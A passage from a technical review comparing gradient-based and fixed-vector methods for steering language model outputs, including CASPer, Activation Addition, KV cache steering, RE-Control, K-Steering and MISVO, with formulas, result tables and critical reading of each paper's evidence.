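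| Method | Similarity, Yelp | Similarity, IMDb | BLEU-4, Yelp | BLEU-4, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked model | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Polyjuice | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| PPLM | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| CASPer | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

CASPer kept far more of the source than PPLM, which was not designed to preserve it. It also had the lowest perplexity of the six methods on both IMDb and Yelp. Madaan and colleagues treat a low BLEU-4 score as a sign of diversity, but the score compares each output with the source, so off-topic text also counts as diverse. The similarity measure is also hard to interpret, because the masked model's outputs score only 0.3 even though they are almost copies. The steering was meant to make the reviews positive, but the results table does not show how often it did.

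The printed samples vary in quality. One reviewer's "save your time and money!!" became "wow. everyone agrees", which reverses the opinion well. Another task was to add a place name to a remark about waiting a year for a film to be cleared in New Zealand, although the remark already named a place. One of CASPer's versions begins "I was given permission to visit the UAE" and no longer mentions the film.

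Such drift matters for the second test, in which Madaan and colleagues added reviews with new place names to the training data of a simple sentiment classifier. They gave each new review the label of its source, assuming that a place name does not change the sentiment. Accuracy rose from 89.9 to 92.0 percent on Yelp and from 90.1 to 91.2 percent on IMDb, so the extra reviews evidently helped even though some had wrong labels. But the test did not include reviews altered by a simpler method, such as inserting place names at random, so gradient steering may account for little of the gain.

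### Three repairs compared

CAT-PAW, ZeroCap and CASPer each repaired a different part of PPLM.

| Method | Weakness removed | Weaknesses that remained |
|---|---|---|
| CAT-PAW | Full pressure where no suitable word fits | Needs telling words; looks one token ahead; slow |
| ZeroCap | Scorer tied to the model's hidden states; blended next token | Looks one token ahead; repeats itself; slow |
| CASPer | No source text to preserve; judgement of unfinished text | Drifts from the source; slow |

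CAT-PAW's fix is the easiest to adopt because it changes one number in the existing update. Its evidence is also the best controlled, since its tests compare the same PPLM with and without the fix, but human judges noticed little improvement in topic control. ZeroCap made the biggest change to what a user can ask for, and people liked its captions. CASPer's evidence is the weakest because its tests do not separate the effect of steering from the effect of BART.

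None of the three methods reduced the computation needed for steering by much. Counted as before, ZeroCap's five updates take about 12 passes through GPT-2 per token, fewer than the 42 for PPLM with a discriminator, but CLIP must also process 512 candidate texts for each partial caption. CASPer's backward passes take little computation because the perturbation is just below the output, but if it rewrites the text at each of its 100 steps, it needs about 100 forward passes for every token of the final version. CAT-PAW keeps all of PPLM's passes and was tested with up to 16 or 20 updates per token for topics, compared with PPLM's original three.

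## Fixed steering vectors and one-time cache edits

PPLM uses most of its computation to find the direction in which to move the cache. If the best direction were the same for every token and every text, a program could compute it once and then add it each time. Researchers call such a constant a steering vector.

### When the gradient reduces to a constant

A logistic classifier computes the probability of an attribute from a hidden state h:

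p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w is a vector of trained weights and b is a constant. The derivative of log p with respect to the score w·h + b is 1 − p, and the gradient of that score with respect to h is w. Multiplying the two gives

∇ log p = (1 − p)·w

The state affects this gradient only through p, so the gradient always points along w and only its length varies. The table shows two states for w = (3, 4) and b = 0. The last column gives the probability after a step of length 0.5.

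| State h | p | Gradient | Gradient divided by its length | p after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.269 | (2.19, 2.92) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.818 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.900 | (0.30, 0.40) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.991 |

The first gradient is seven times as long as the second. PPLM's setting for discriminators, γ = 1, divides each gradient by its length. This removes the only difference between them, so both states move by (0.3, 0.4). Ten updates of length 0.05 would end at the same point, so a program can replace the loop of updates with one addition. It can also take the direction directly from the classifier's weights, without a backward pass.

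A fixed vector can replace the classifier's gradient only if the classifier is linear, has two classes and takes as input the same vector that the program changes. With PPLM's five sentiment classes, the gradient's direction depends on the class probabilities, and with a nonlinear classifier it varies with the state.

### Why PPLM's direction keeps changing

PPLM changes the cache, but its classifier reads the last layer, so backpropagation has to carry w back through everything in between. A single attention layer is enough to show what happens. Suppose the classifier reads the attention output h = Σ a(j)·v(j). The gradients for the cached value and key of token j are then

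for v(j): (1 − p) · a(j) · w

for k(j): (1 − p) · a(j) · [w·(v(j) − h)] · q / √d

Each value still moves along w, but the attention weights determine how far. If the current token's weights on two cached values are both 0.5, the values move equally far. If the next token's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first value moves nine times as far as the second, which turns the combined direction by 39 degrees.

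The keys vary more because each key moves along the current query q, which is different for every token. A key moves towards q if its value scores better than the average value h and away from q if the value scores worse, so the same key can move in opposite directions at different points in a text.

In PPLM, the gradient also flows through the later layers, the next-word probabilities and a second pass with an averaged embedding. A fixed vector can capture only what the gradients for different texts have in common, much as PiLM's controller learned an average of many updates.

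### From one vector per sentence to one pair of prompts

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, still used gradient descent, but they finished it before the model wrote anything. For a given sentence x, they searched for the one vector z that makes the frozen model most likely to write x:

z = argmax Σ log p(x(t) | x(<t), z)

The program adds z to the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The test sentences came from films, books, news and Wikipedia. When the program added the vector in layer 6 at every token, the model reproduced them perfectly, with a BLEU-4 of 100. Adding it only at the first token still gave 99.8, even though the vector can then influence later words only through the words already written and the keys and values that higher layers compute for the first token. The choice of layer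 mattered much more. BLEU-4 fell to 34 when the program added the vector at the input embeddings, and to 7 when it added the vector just before the output.

To change sentiment, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews separately and used the difference between the two averages as a fixed sentiment direction. Adding 1.5 times the positive direction to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" changed "bland" to "tasty". Steering "the taste is excellent!" toward negative sentiment had no effect at a strength of 1, produced a loop of "bitter taste is bitter" at 1.5, and produced "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. The method did about as well as an autoencoder built for the task, but it requires a separate round of gradient descent for each new input sentence.

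*Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) calls PPLM "an early antecedent" of its method, which needs no gradients. The user supplies two prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate". The program runs the model on both, records the activations that enter a chosen layer, subtracts one set from the other and multiplies the difference by a coefficient, typically between 3 and 15. It then adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first token, before the model continues the text. With the vector made from "Love" and "Hate", GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

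The extra computation is one short forward pass for each of the two prompts. Its share of the running time fell as models grew from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

The main sentiment test used 1,000 film reviews, and the model had to continue each one with the opposite sentiment. The language models were OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). FUDGE is the weighted decoding method that did well on restaurant facts, and PREADD contrasts two sets of predictions.

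| Method | Turned negative (%) | Perplexity | Turned positive (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 17.5 | 9.0 | 44.5 | 9.4 |
| OPT, prompting | 30.7 | 53.5 | 36.5 | 50.9 |
| OPT, Activation Addition | 43.2 | 24.2 | 56.4 | 21.0 |
| FUDGE | 53.2 | 25.1 | 55.1 | 22.7 |
| OPT, PREADD | 63.1 | 68.4 | 62.4 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 13.8 | 5.8 | 41.7 | 6.1 |
| LLaMA-3, Activation Addition | 26.8 | 8.6 | 66.9 | 15.2 |

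Activation Addition changed the sentiment noticeably but raised perplexity to between 1.5 and 2.7 times its unsteered level. In Turner and colleagues' table, FUDGE turned reviews negative ten percentage points more often than Activation Addition, at nearly the same perplexity. This contradicts their claim that the only method to beat theirs at this task was far less fluent. Prompting did badly, but OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result is weak evidence about prompting current models.

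On prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, average toxicity scores fell only slightly, from 0.134 to 0.112 with OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 with LLaMA-3.

A vector computed from prompts also depends on how the user writes them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors built from the same data with different prompt formats. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), so some pairs of formats produced almost unrelated vectors for the same property.

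### One edit after the prompt

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, apply the same idea to the part of the model that PPLM changes. Their aim was to make small models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts containing worked examples. In the positive prompt the examples include the reasoning, and in the negative one they give only the answers. At each layer, the program takes the key and the value of the last token in each prompt and averages the differences over N pairs:

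S_k = (1/N) · Σ [k(positive) − k(negative)]

S_v = (1/N) · Σ [v(positive) − v(negative)]

To steer a new text, the model reads the prompt as usual. The program then changes the cached key and value of the prompt's final token once, in every layer:

k* = k + c_k · S_k

v* = v + c_v · S_v

After that, generation runs normally. One edit can be enough because it stays in the cache. If a later token attends to the edited position with weight a, the new value adds a·c_v·S_v to that token's attention output. The new key changes the weight itself, multiplying the position's unnormalized weight by exp(c_k · q·S_k / √d) before the layer rescales all the weights to sum to one. PPLM with a discriminator would make 1,000 updates over 100 tokens. This method makes only one, but it can't adjust to what the model writes afterward.

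Belitsky and colleagues argue that their edit avoids the compounding that makes other steering unstable, because the model never reprocesses a past token's keys and values. This is true of the edited entries, but the edit still affects the keys and values of new tokens, as edits do in PPLM. Unlike PPLM, their method doesn't add a further edit at each step.

They tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CSQA) and questions about everyday physics (PIQA). The table averages the published accuracies over the six models. "Step-by-step prompt" means adding "Let's think step by step". The activation steering method adds a vector to the hidden states while the model writes.

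| Accuracy (%) | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | CSQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.9 | 49.1 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 61.1 | 50.9 | 56.3 | 68.2 |
| Activation steering | 60.6 | 49.6 | 55.2 | 66.3 |
| Cache steering | 62.6 | 49.1 | 56.8 | 67.5 |

Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Cache steering did not help with arithmetic, where step-by-step reasoning should matter most. The five-word prompt did about as well as cache steering overall.

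The gains were larger with Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy on a subset of the MATH benchmark rose from 66.2 to 73.6 percent, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 45.0 percent, or nine more correct answers. The prompt produced the same gain.

The cache edit adds almost no time per token. On an Nvidia H100, the model took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without the edit, and about 15 with activation steering. But with the edit, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 297 tokens instead of 156, so a complete answer took nearly twice as long.

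The edit had a clearer effect on the form of the reasoning than on its accuracy. With vectors built from five styles of explanation, the smallest model used the intended style in 90 to 95 percent of its answers for three styles, including reasoning by analogy. The rates for the other two, which were less common formats, were 35 and 15 percent.

### Against prompting and fine-tuning

The largest early comparison was *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which the model has to work into its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that gets zero on any one of them gets zero overall.

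Bao, Li and colleagues later added stronger vectors and a larger model in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). They found their vectors by gradient descent on example answers, as Subramani and colleagues did, but trained one vector per concept instead of one per sentence. One version acts on every token, while the other acts on only a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt and works mainly by changing their cache entries. The training objective, which rewards the steered answer over the ordinary one, builds on *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept.

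| Overall score (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Fine-tuning, LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | – |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | – |
| Difference between average activations | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Linear classifier's weights w | 0.095 | 0.108 | – |
| Trained vector, every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector, a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

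The simple difference vector, a close relative of Activation Addition, did far worse than prompting and fine-tuning. The constant direction w from a linear classifier did worse still, although Wu and colleagues found that such classifiers were among the best at detecting whether a text contains a concept. A classifier can rely on anything that separates its training examples, including features that barely influence what the model writes next. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. They take their steering directions from the part that rebuilds the activations, not the part that detects features. With better-chosen features, their method came close to LoRA but still did worse than prompting.

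Training closes much of the gap with prompting. The prompt-only vectors beat prompting on the smallest and largest models but did clearly worse on Gemma-2-9B. Their lead on Qwen is small and was measured on only 100 concepts.

Prompting did better in a broader test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma models and also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but all of these caused more side effects. The test did not include Bao and colleagues' prompt-only vectors.

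Results also depend on the target behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. Vectors scored 90.8 and prompts 87.9 for personality traits, but vectors scored only 51.4 and prompts 89.1 for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie. A name in a prompt lets the model use everything it learned about the person, and a single direction probably can't do that. Similarly, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that prompting remained best on AxBench, while its own method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion.

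Vectors have a clearer advantage when the user's text opposes the steering. When Bao and colleagues added requests to avoid the concept, prompting became the weakest method because the model had two conflicting instructions. A vector that acts on every token was the most resistant to these requests.

### What happens when the vector is too strong

Fixed vectors damage text at high strengths much as PPLM does. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting, though the trials may include strengths that no one would use in practice.

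Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the pattern using a simplified model. They prove that when the steering strength α is small, the average loss in prediction quality grows with its square, so halving α cuts the loss to a quarter. The probability of the wanted concept follows an S-shaped curve as α increases. A moderate strength can therefore make the concept much more likely while barely harming prediction. Tests on eleven language models mostly showed the same two curves.

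At the other extreme, as α grows very large, the next-word distribution becomes the same for every prompt. A transformer rescales its activations before it computes the word scores, so a large enough vector outweighs everything else. Suppose two prompts lead to the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Adding 10 times the vector (0.6, 0.8) gives (7, 8) and (6, 9), which are only 7.5 degrees apart. For the concept "joy", the most probable words at α = 200 included "happiness" and "laughter". PPLM's loops produce much the same kind of text, but they build up through repetition.

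Newer models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that applying a vector uniformly at high strength made Qwen3.6-27B lose coherence. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), perplexity and repetition rose sharply when the steering strength exceeded its best value. That paper's remedies include rescaling the steered activations to their original length and penalising repeated words.

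Standard tests don't always reveal the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that coherence fell as a trait grew stronger, and that scores for fluency and knowledge did not predict when this would happen. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried to set the strength more carefully. For each of seven behaviours in four models, Raj chose the setting that had the largest effect while lowering scores on three multiple-choice tests by no more than a fixed number of percentage points. With a one-point limit, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings still steered the model and stayed within the limit on new questions, and with a three-point limit, 72.7 percent did. Some of the settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three tests.

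Limiting where the vector acts helps more than reducing its strength. Bao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B arithmetic problems while steering it towards unrelated concepts. The model's accuracy was 97 percent without steering and 93 percent with a steering prompt. With the preference-trained vectors, accuracy was 7 percent when the vector acted on every token and 79 percent when it acted on a few prompt tokens.

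## Classifier and value gradients on recent models

A fixed vector makes the same change regardless of the text so far. Since 2024, several research groups have gone back to computing a new direction for each input, now on models trained to follow instructions. They avoid most of PPLM's computation by editing the same hidden state that the scorer takes as input, so the gradient passes only through the scorer, a small network, rather than through the language model.

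### Predicting the final reward

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, introduced RE-Control, which aims to make a chatbot's answers more helpful and less harmful. A reward model r, trained on people's choices between answers, scores each finished answer. Kong and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations back to PPLM, and their notation is nearly the same. If o(t) is the last layer's hidden state, the program adds an edit u(t) before it draws the next token:

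y(t) ~ Softmax(W·(o(t) + u(t)))

The general version of the method also allows edits to the cached keys and values, but the experiments changed only o(t).

The direction of the edit comes from a value network V with two or three layers. Given a hidden state, it predicts the reward that the finished answer will get on average if the language model continues without steering. Kong and colleagues had the language model write one answer to each training prompt, and then trained V to minimise

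Σ (V(o(t)) − target(t))², where target(t) = r at the last token and V(o(t+1)) at every earlier one

Only the last token has a real reward as its target. The target for each earlier state is the prediction for the next state, so information about the reward spreads backwards through the answer as training goes on.

A value network addresses PPLM's limitation of looking only one token ahead. Suppose a model continues "The food is not" with "only cheap but delicious" 30 percent of the time, which earns a reward of 1, and with "good" 70 percent of the time, which earns 0. The value after "not" is the expected reward, 0.3. If "The food is edible" leads to an average reward of 0.2, a good value network scores "not" higher than "edible", even though the unfinished sentence sounds worse.

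The prediction assumes that the rest of the answer will be unsteered, which is false when the program keeps editing. Kong and colleagues accept this inaccuracy because repeated rounds of steering and retraining could move the model far from its original behaviour.

While the model writes, the edit starts at zero for each token and follows the gradient n times:

u ← u + α·∇V(o + u)

Unlike PPLM, the program doesn't divide the gradient by its length. In theory the method maximises the expected reward minus λ·Σ‖u(t)‖², but in practice Kong and colleagues leave out the penalty and limit the edit by keeping the step size α and the number of steps n small. If the gradient is never longer than G, the edit is never longer than nαG. They used n = 30 and α = 0.5 for Vicuna-7B on one dataset, and n = 200 and α = 0.2 for Falcon-7B.

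Editing the last layer has two drawbacks. The change never enters the cache, as with CASPer, and it only multiplies each word's probability by exp(w·u) and rescales, where w is the word's output vector and u is the change to the last layer's output. This makes it a kind of weighted decoding, although words with similar vectors still become more likely together.

The other drawback is that the value network scores the same vector that the program is changing, so an update can raise the predicted reward without improving the words. PPLM's code prevents this by treating the current state as a constant. Kong and colleagues saw a similar problem when they increased α. The average reward rose and then fell, and with too much steering the scores for diversity and coherence dropped almost to zero.

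### What RE-Control gained and what it cost

The tests used two datasets of human preferences, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (questions and answers from Reddit). GPT-4 compared each generated answer with the one people preferred in the dataset. The table, from Kong and colleagues' NeurIPS paper, gives the percentage of comparisons that the generated answer won.

| Model and dataset | Unsteered | Fixed vector | Prompting | RE-Control | RE-Control with prompting |
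|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 57.6 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 75.6 | 80.3 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 42.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 62.6 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 40.3 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 56.3 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 71.0 | 77.0 |

With 300 prompts, chance can move one of these percentages by five or six points. RE-Control's lead over the unsteered model is much larger than that in every row. Its lead of 5 to 14 points over the fixed vector is more interesting, because that vector came from a linear predictor of reward on the same layer. But the gain may come partly from better training data, since the linear predictor learned from the state at the end of the prompt, while the value network learned from states throughout the answer. The prompting baseline was also weak. It was one stock sentence about a helpful, detailed and polite assistant.

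RE-Control differs most from PPLM in running time. Vicuna-7B took 0.60 hours to answer the HH-RLHF test prompts without steering and 0.85 hours with it, or 42 percent longer. RE-Control adds less time than PPLM mostly because its value network is much smaller than the language model. A three-layer value network with 4,096 units per layer has about 34 million weights, 0.5 percent as many as the language model. Thirty updates need 60 passes through it, which adds about 30 percent to the arithmetic for each token. Thirty PPLM updates with a discriminator would take the equivalent of 120 passes through the language model. Falcon-7B, which used 200 updates, took 2.9 times as long with RE-Control as without steering.

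These times are for batches of about 32 prompts. Kong and colleagues also tested controlled decoding, a form of weighted decoding that used the same value network to rank candidate tokens. It took 32 hours to reach a similar win rate of 74.6 percent. Most of that gap may be due to software, since their code for controlled decoding could not process prompts in batches. In a fairer test without batches, RE-Control won 75 percent of comparisons in about 155 minutes, against 62 percent for controlled decoding in the same time. Giving RE-Control more time eventually lowered its win rate, because the additional updates exploited errors in the value network.

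The value network also has to be trained. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) objects that training it for SHP required answers to 349,000 prompts and storage for all their hidden states. PPLM's sentiment classifier needed a few thousand labelled sentences. A different reward requires a new value network, although the language model stays unchanged.

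### A second test of the value network

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, reran RE-Control with its official code and tried to improve its training. HH-RLHF and SHP consist of pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, but RE-Control learns only from the scores of single answers. Pref-CTRL adds two terms to the loss:

−log σ(V(preferred) − V(rejected)) + (V(generated) − V(preferred))²

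Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and each V is the value at an answer's last token. The first term separates the values of preferred and rejected answers. The second keeps the values of the model's own answer and the preferred answer close together, so that the network doesn't learn extreme values. Ashrafi and colleagues found that using the first term alone sometimes made results worse, which they attribute to answers that exploit the value network.

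With both terms, Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve combinations of two models, two datasets and three judges. Ten of the leads were 1.6 points or less. The table marks even a lead of 0.2 points as statistically significant, but on 1,000 prompts that is a net gain of two answers, too few for any sound test to count as significant. The consistent leads suggest a real but small improvement.

In the rerun, the choice of judge mattered more than the choice of method. With Vicuna-7B on SHP, RE-Control won 66.8 percent of comparisons when Llama-3.3-70B judged and 53.5 percent when GPT-5.1 judged the same answers. Kong and colleagues had found that RE-Control earned a higher average reward than direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, but in the rerun DPO had the higher win rate in eleven of twelve comparisons. RE-Control is therefore probably a lower-compute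 substitute for fine-tuning rather than an improvement on it.

Choosing the best of several unsteered answers did well here too. On HH-RLHF with Hermes-3, a fine-tuned Llama model of 8 billion parameters, it won 85.3, 78.9 and 72.1 percent of comparisons under the three judges, while Pref-CTRL won 85.7, 84.3 and 73.6 percent. The difference was clear only under the second judge. Ashrafi and colleagues used 100 updates per token and warn that the best step size and number of updates may vary by domain, as the best settings for PPLM did.

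### Several styles from one classifier

RE-Control follows a single reward. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, wanted to combine several styles in one answer, for which the usual method is to average one fixed vector per style. Their method, K-Steering, trains a single classifier for all K styles. The classifier takes a hidden state from one layer, passes it through two layers of 256 units, and gives each style a logit z. The loss is

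L = average z of the unwanted styles − average z of the wanted styles

and the program moves each hidden state a against its gradient:

a ← a − α·∇L

To get an expert and concise answer without empathy, a user would minimise z(empathetic) − ½·[z(expert) + z(concise)]. Other combinations use different logits and require no further training. When the program makes multiple updates, it shrinks α by a constant factor each time.

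With a linear classifier, K-Steering would reduce to averaging fixed vectors. The hidden layers make the direction vary because their units switch on and off. Suppose that

z = ReLU(a₁) + ReLU(a₂ − 1)

At the state (1, 0), only the first unit is active, and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1, 2), both units are active, and the gradient is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the first gradient. The text affects the gradient's direction only by determining which units are active.

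A logit z also has no maximum, and its gradient can stay just as strong when the style is already obvious, whereas the gradient of log p fades as p approaches 1. The loss therefore doesn't keep the updates from going too far.

Oozeer and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens in the text. The classifier handles each token's state separately, so the gradient for one token depends only on that token's state, and averaging just divides it by the number of tokens. Averaging therefore doesn't let the update take the whole sequence into account, although they suggest it does. Any context has to come from the hidden state itself.

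### K-Steering against fixed vectors

The tests used six conversational tones and ten styles of debate, such as arguing from precedent or from data. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. For each combination of styles and each method, Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest step size at which GPT-4o mini still rated the text as coherent. This makes the comparison fair because it tests each method at its own limit.

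They measured success with a second classifier on the model's last layer, then had GPT-4o mini judge the combinations where that classifier showed the largest differences between the two methods. The table averages their published results over five model-dataset pairs. The classifier columns show how much the probability of the wanted styles rose compared with unsteered text, and the judge columns show a score from 0 to 1. The fixed vectors are differences between average activations.

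| Styles combined | Classifier, fixed vectors | Classifier, K-Steering | Judge, fixed vectors | Judge, K-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

K-Steering clearly won with a single style. With three styles, the case that motivated the method, the two methods did almost equally well with the judge, which preferred the fixed vectors in three of the five pairs. The classifier used for scoring may overrate K-Steering, because it has the same architecture as the one that supplies the gradient. The fixed vectors did better with two tones on Mistral-7B (0.12 against 0.09 in the paper's table), although Oozeer and colleagues write that K-Steering won or tied in every case.

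K-Steering's advantage over fixed vectors disappeared when steering was applied at every layer instead of one. On six pairs of debate styles, each method won two and they tied on two. The fixed vectors averaged 0.78 and K-Steering 0.75 on a score that combines success, strength and coherence. If a fixed vector can match K-Steering by acting at more layers, the total strength of the intervention may matter more than the changing direction.

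With a small α, results kept improving over ten updates, but with an α above about 3, the text soon became incoherent and the score fell to zero. The best results came from two updates with α set to 2.6 or 3.0.

Oozeer and colleagues also checked for damage to general knowledge with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Fixed vectors lowered Llama's accuracy from 57.3 percent to between 52.8 and 55.5 percent, while K-Steering left it at 57.3 percent for one, two and three tones. The K-Steering scores are averages over many combinations, so their match with the unsteered score to three digits suggests that the steering barely affected this test. The result therefore doesn't show that K-Steering would be harmless where it has a strong effect.

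The analysis of computation gives formulas but no running times. According to these formulas, K-Steering takes several orders of magnitude more computation than adding a vector, but the extra computation is still small compared with running the language model. For Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier has about 850,000 weights, and one update adds roughly 0.05 percent to the arithmetic of a pass through the language model.

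### Measuring the size of an edit by its effect on the words

Both methods control the strength of steering through the step size, and both fail when it is too large. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) instead combines the reward and the original model into a single energy function and samples from it with Langevin steps, the technique behind PPLM, on models as large as LLaMA-3 8B. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another alternative, a method called MISVO that improves the penalty.

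MISVO edits the last hidden state, as RE-Control does, but it has no value network. For each prompt, it keeps one vector u(t) for every position in the answer. In each round the model writes K complete answers, a scorer gives each a reward R(i), and the program updates all the vectors together:

u(t) ← u(t) + η·[ (1/K)·Σ (R(i) − R̄(i))·Wᵀ(e(i) − p(i)) − λ·F(t)·u(t) ]

Here η is the step size, and R̄(i) is the average reward of the other answers. The vector e(i) has a 1 for the word that answer i used at position t and zeros elsewhere, and p(i) contains the probabilities of all the words at that position. If answer i's reward is higher than R̄(i), the update makes its words more likely. Like PiLM, this method uses REINFORCE, but computing the gradient involves only the output matrix W. The scorer can be any program, including a set of software tests.

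A weakness of this design is that position 40 gets the same vector in every answer, even though one answer may be starting a sentence there and another may be in the middle of a name. RE-Control instead computes its edit from the text the model has written so far.

The last term is the penalty. The obvious choice would be the squared length of u(t), but two edits of equal length can have very different effects on the next word. Entesari and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix instead:

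F = Wᵀ·(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·W, so that KL(steered ‖ original) ≈ ½·uᵀ·F·u

The right-hand side is half the variance of the changes that u makes to the words' logits, with each word weighted by its original probability. It is zero for an edit that raises all the logits equally, which is correct because such an edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The program estimates F once, from the first round of unsteered answers, and reuses it.

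The approximation holds only for small edits. The table shows a two-word vocabulary in which steering raises the logit of one word.

| Word's original probability | Change in its logit | Penalty, ½·uᵀ·F·u | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.05 | 6.4 |

The penalty is fairly accurate in the first two rows. For large edits, it is far too high for a common word and far too low for a rare one. The last row is the dangerous case, since the edit makes a one-in-a-thousand word 96 percent likely with almost no penalty. Entesari and colleagues prove bounds on the error but acknowledge that these bounds don't guarantee a small divergence after strong steering.

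Their experiments have a control that the earlier work on PiLM lacked. MISVO generates 256 or 1,024 answers per prompt and returns the best one, and the baseline returns the best of the same number of unsteered answers. AISP, the method of *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, applies random edits to the same hidden states and favours those that earn high rewards. The experiments used 500 prompts from SHP, scored by a reward model, and 120 programming problems from MBPP+, scored by the percentage of tests the code passed.

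| Task and model | Best unsteered answer | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP reward, LFM2.5 (1.2B) | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| SHP reward, Gemma 3 (4B) | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| SHP reward, Llama-3 (8B) | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| SHP reward, Phi-4 (14B) | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| MBPP+ tests passed (%), LFM2.5 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 73.9 |
| MBPP+ tests passed (%), Gemma 3 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| MBPP+ tests passed (%), Llama-3 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 73.3 |

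MISVO had the highest score in five of the seven rows and tied with plain selection in another, which Entesari and colleagues count as a sixth win. The programming results are more convincing because passing a test is an objective measure, but the gains there are between zero and four points. On SHP, the same reward model guided the search and graded the result, and a higher reward does not always mean better text. When Kong and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, for example, controlled decoding earned a higher reward than RE-Control (4.40 against 3.51) but won fewer comparisons (49.6 percent against 58.0).

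The penalty did limit how far steering shifted the word probabilities. On 100 prompts with the smallest model, the total KL divergence over an answer was 48 with MISVO, 162 with the same method without a penalty, and 304 with AISP. MISVO also had the highest reward. A version that instead penalized the squared length of the edits kept the divergence below 1, so it hardly steered. Its best answer should therefore have scored about the same as the best unsteered answer, but it scored 8.39 and the unsteered answer scored 8.89. Since two nearly identical procedures differed by 0.5 points, MISVO's 0.7-point lead over selection in this test is less convincing, although MISVO also led in the larger tests.

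MISVO suits users who would generate hundreds of answers anyway. It has to compute updates as well as generate the answers, and its peak memory use was higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

### Learning the whole path in advance

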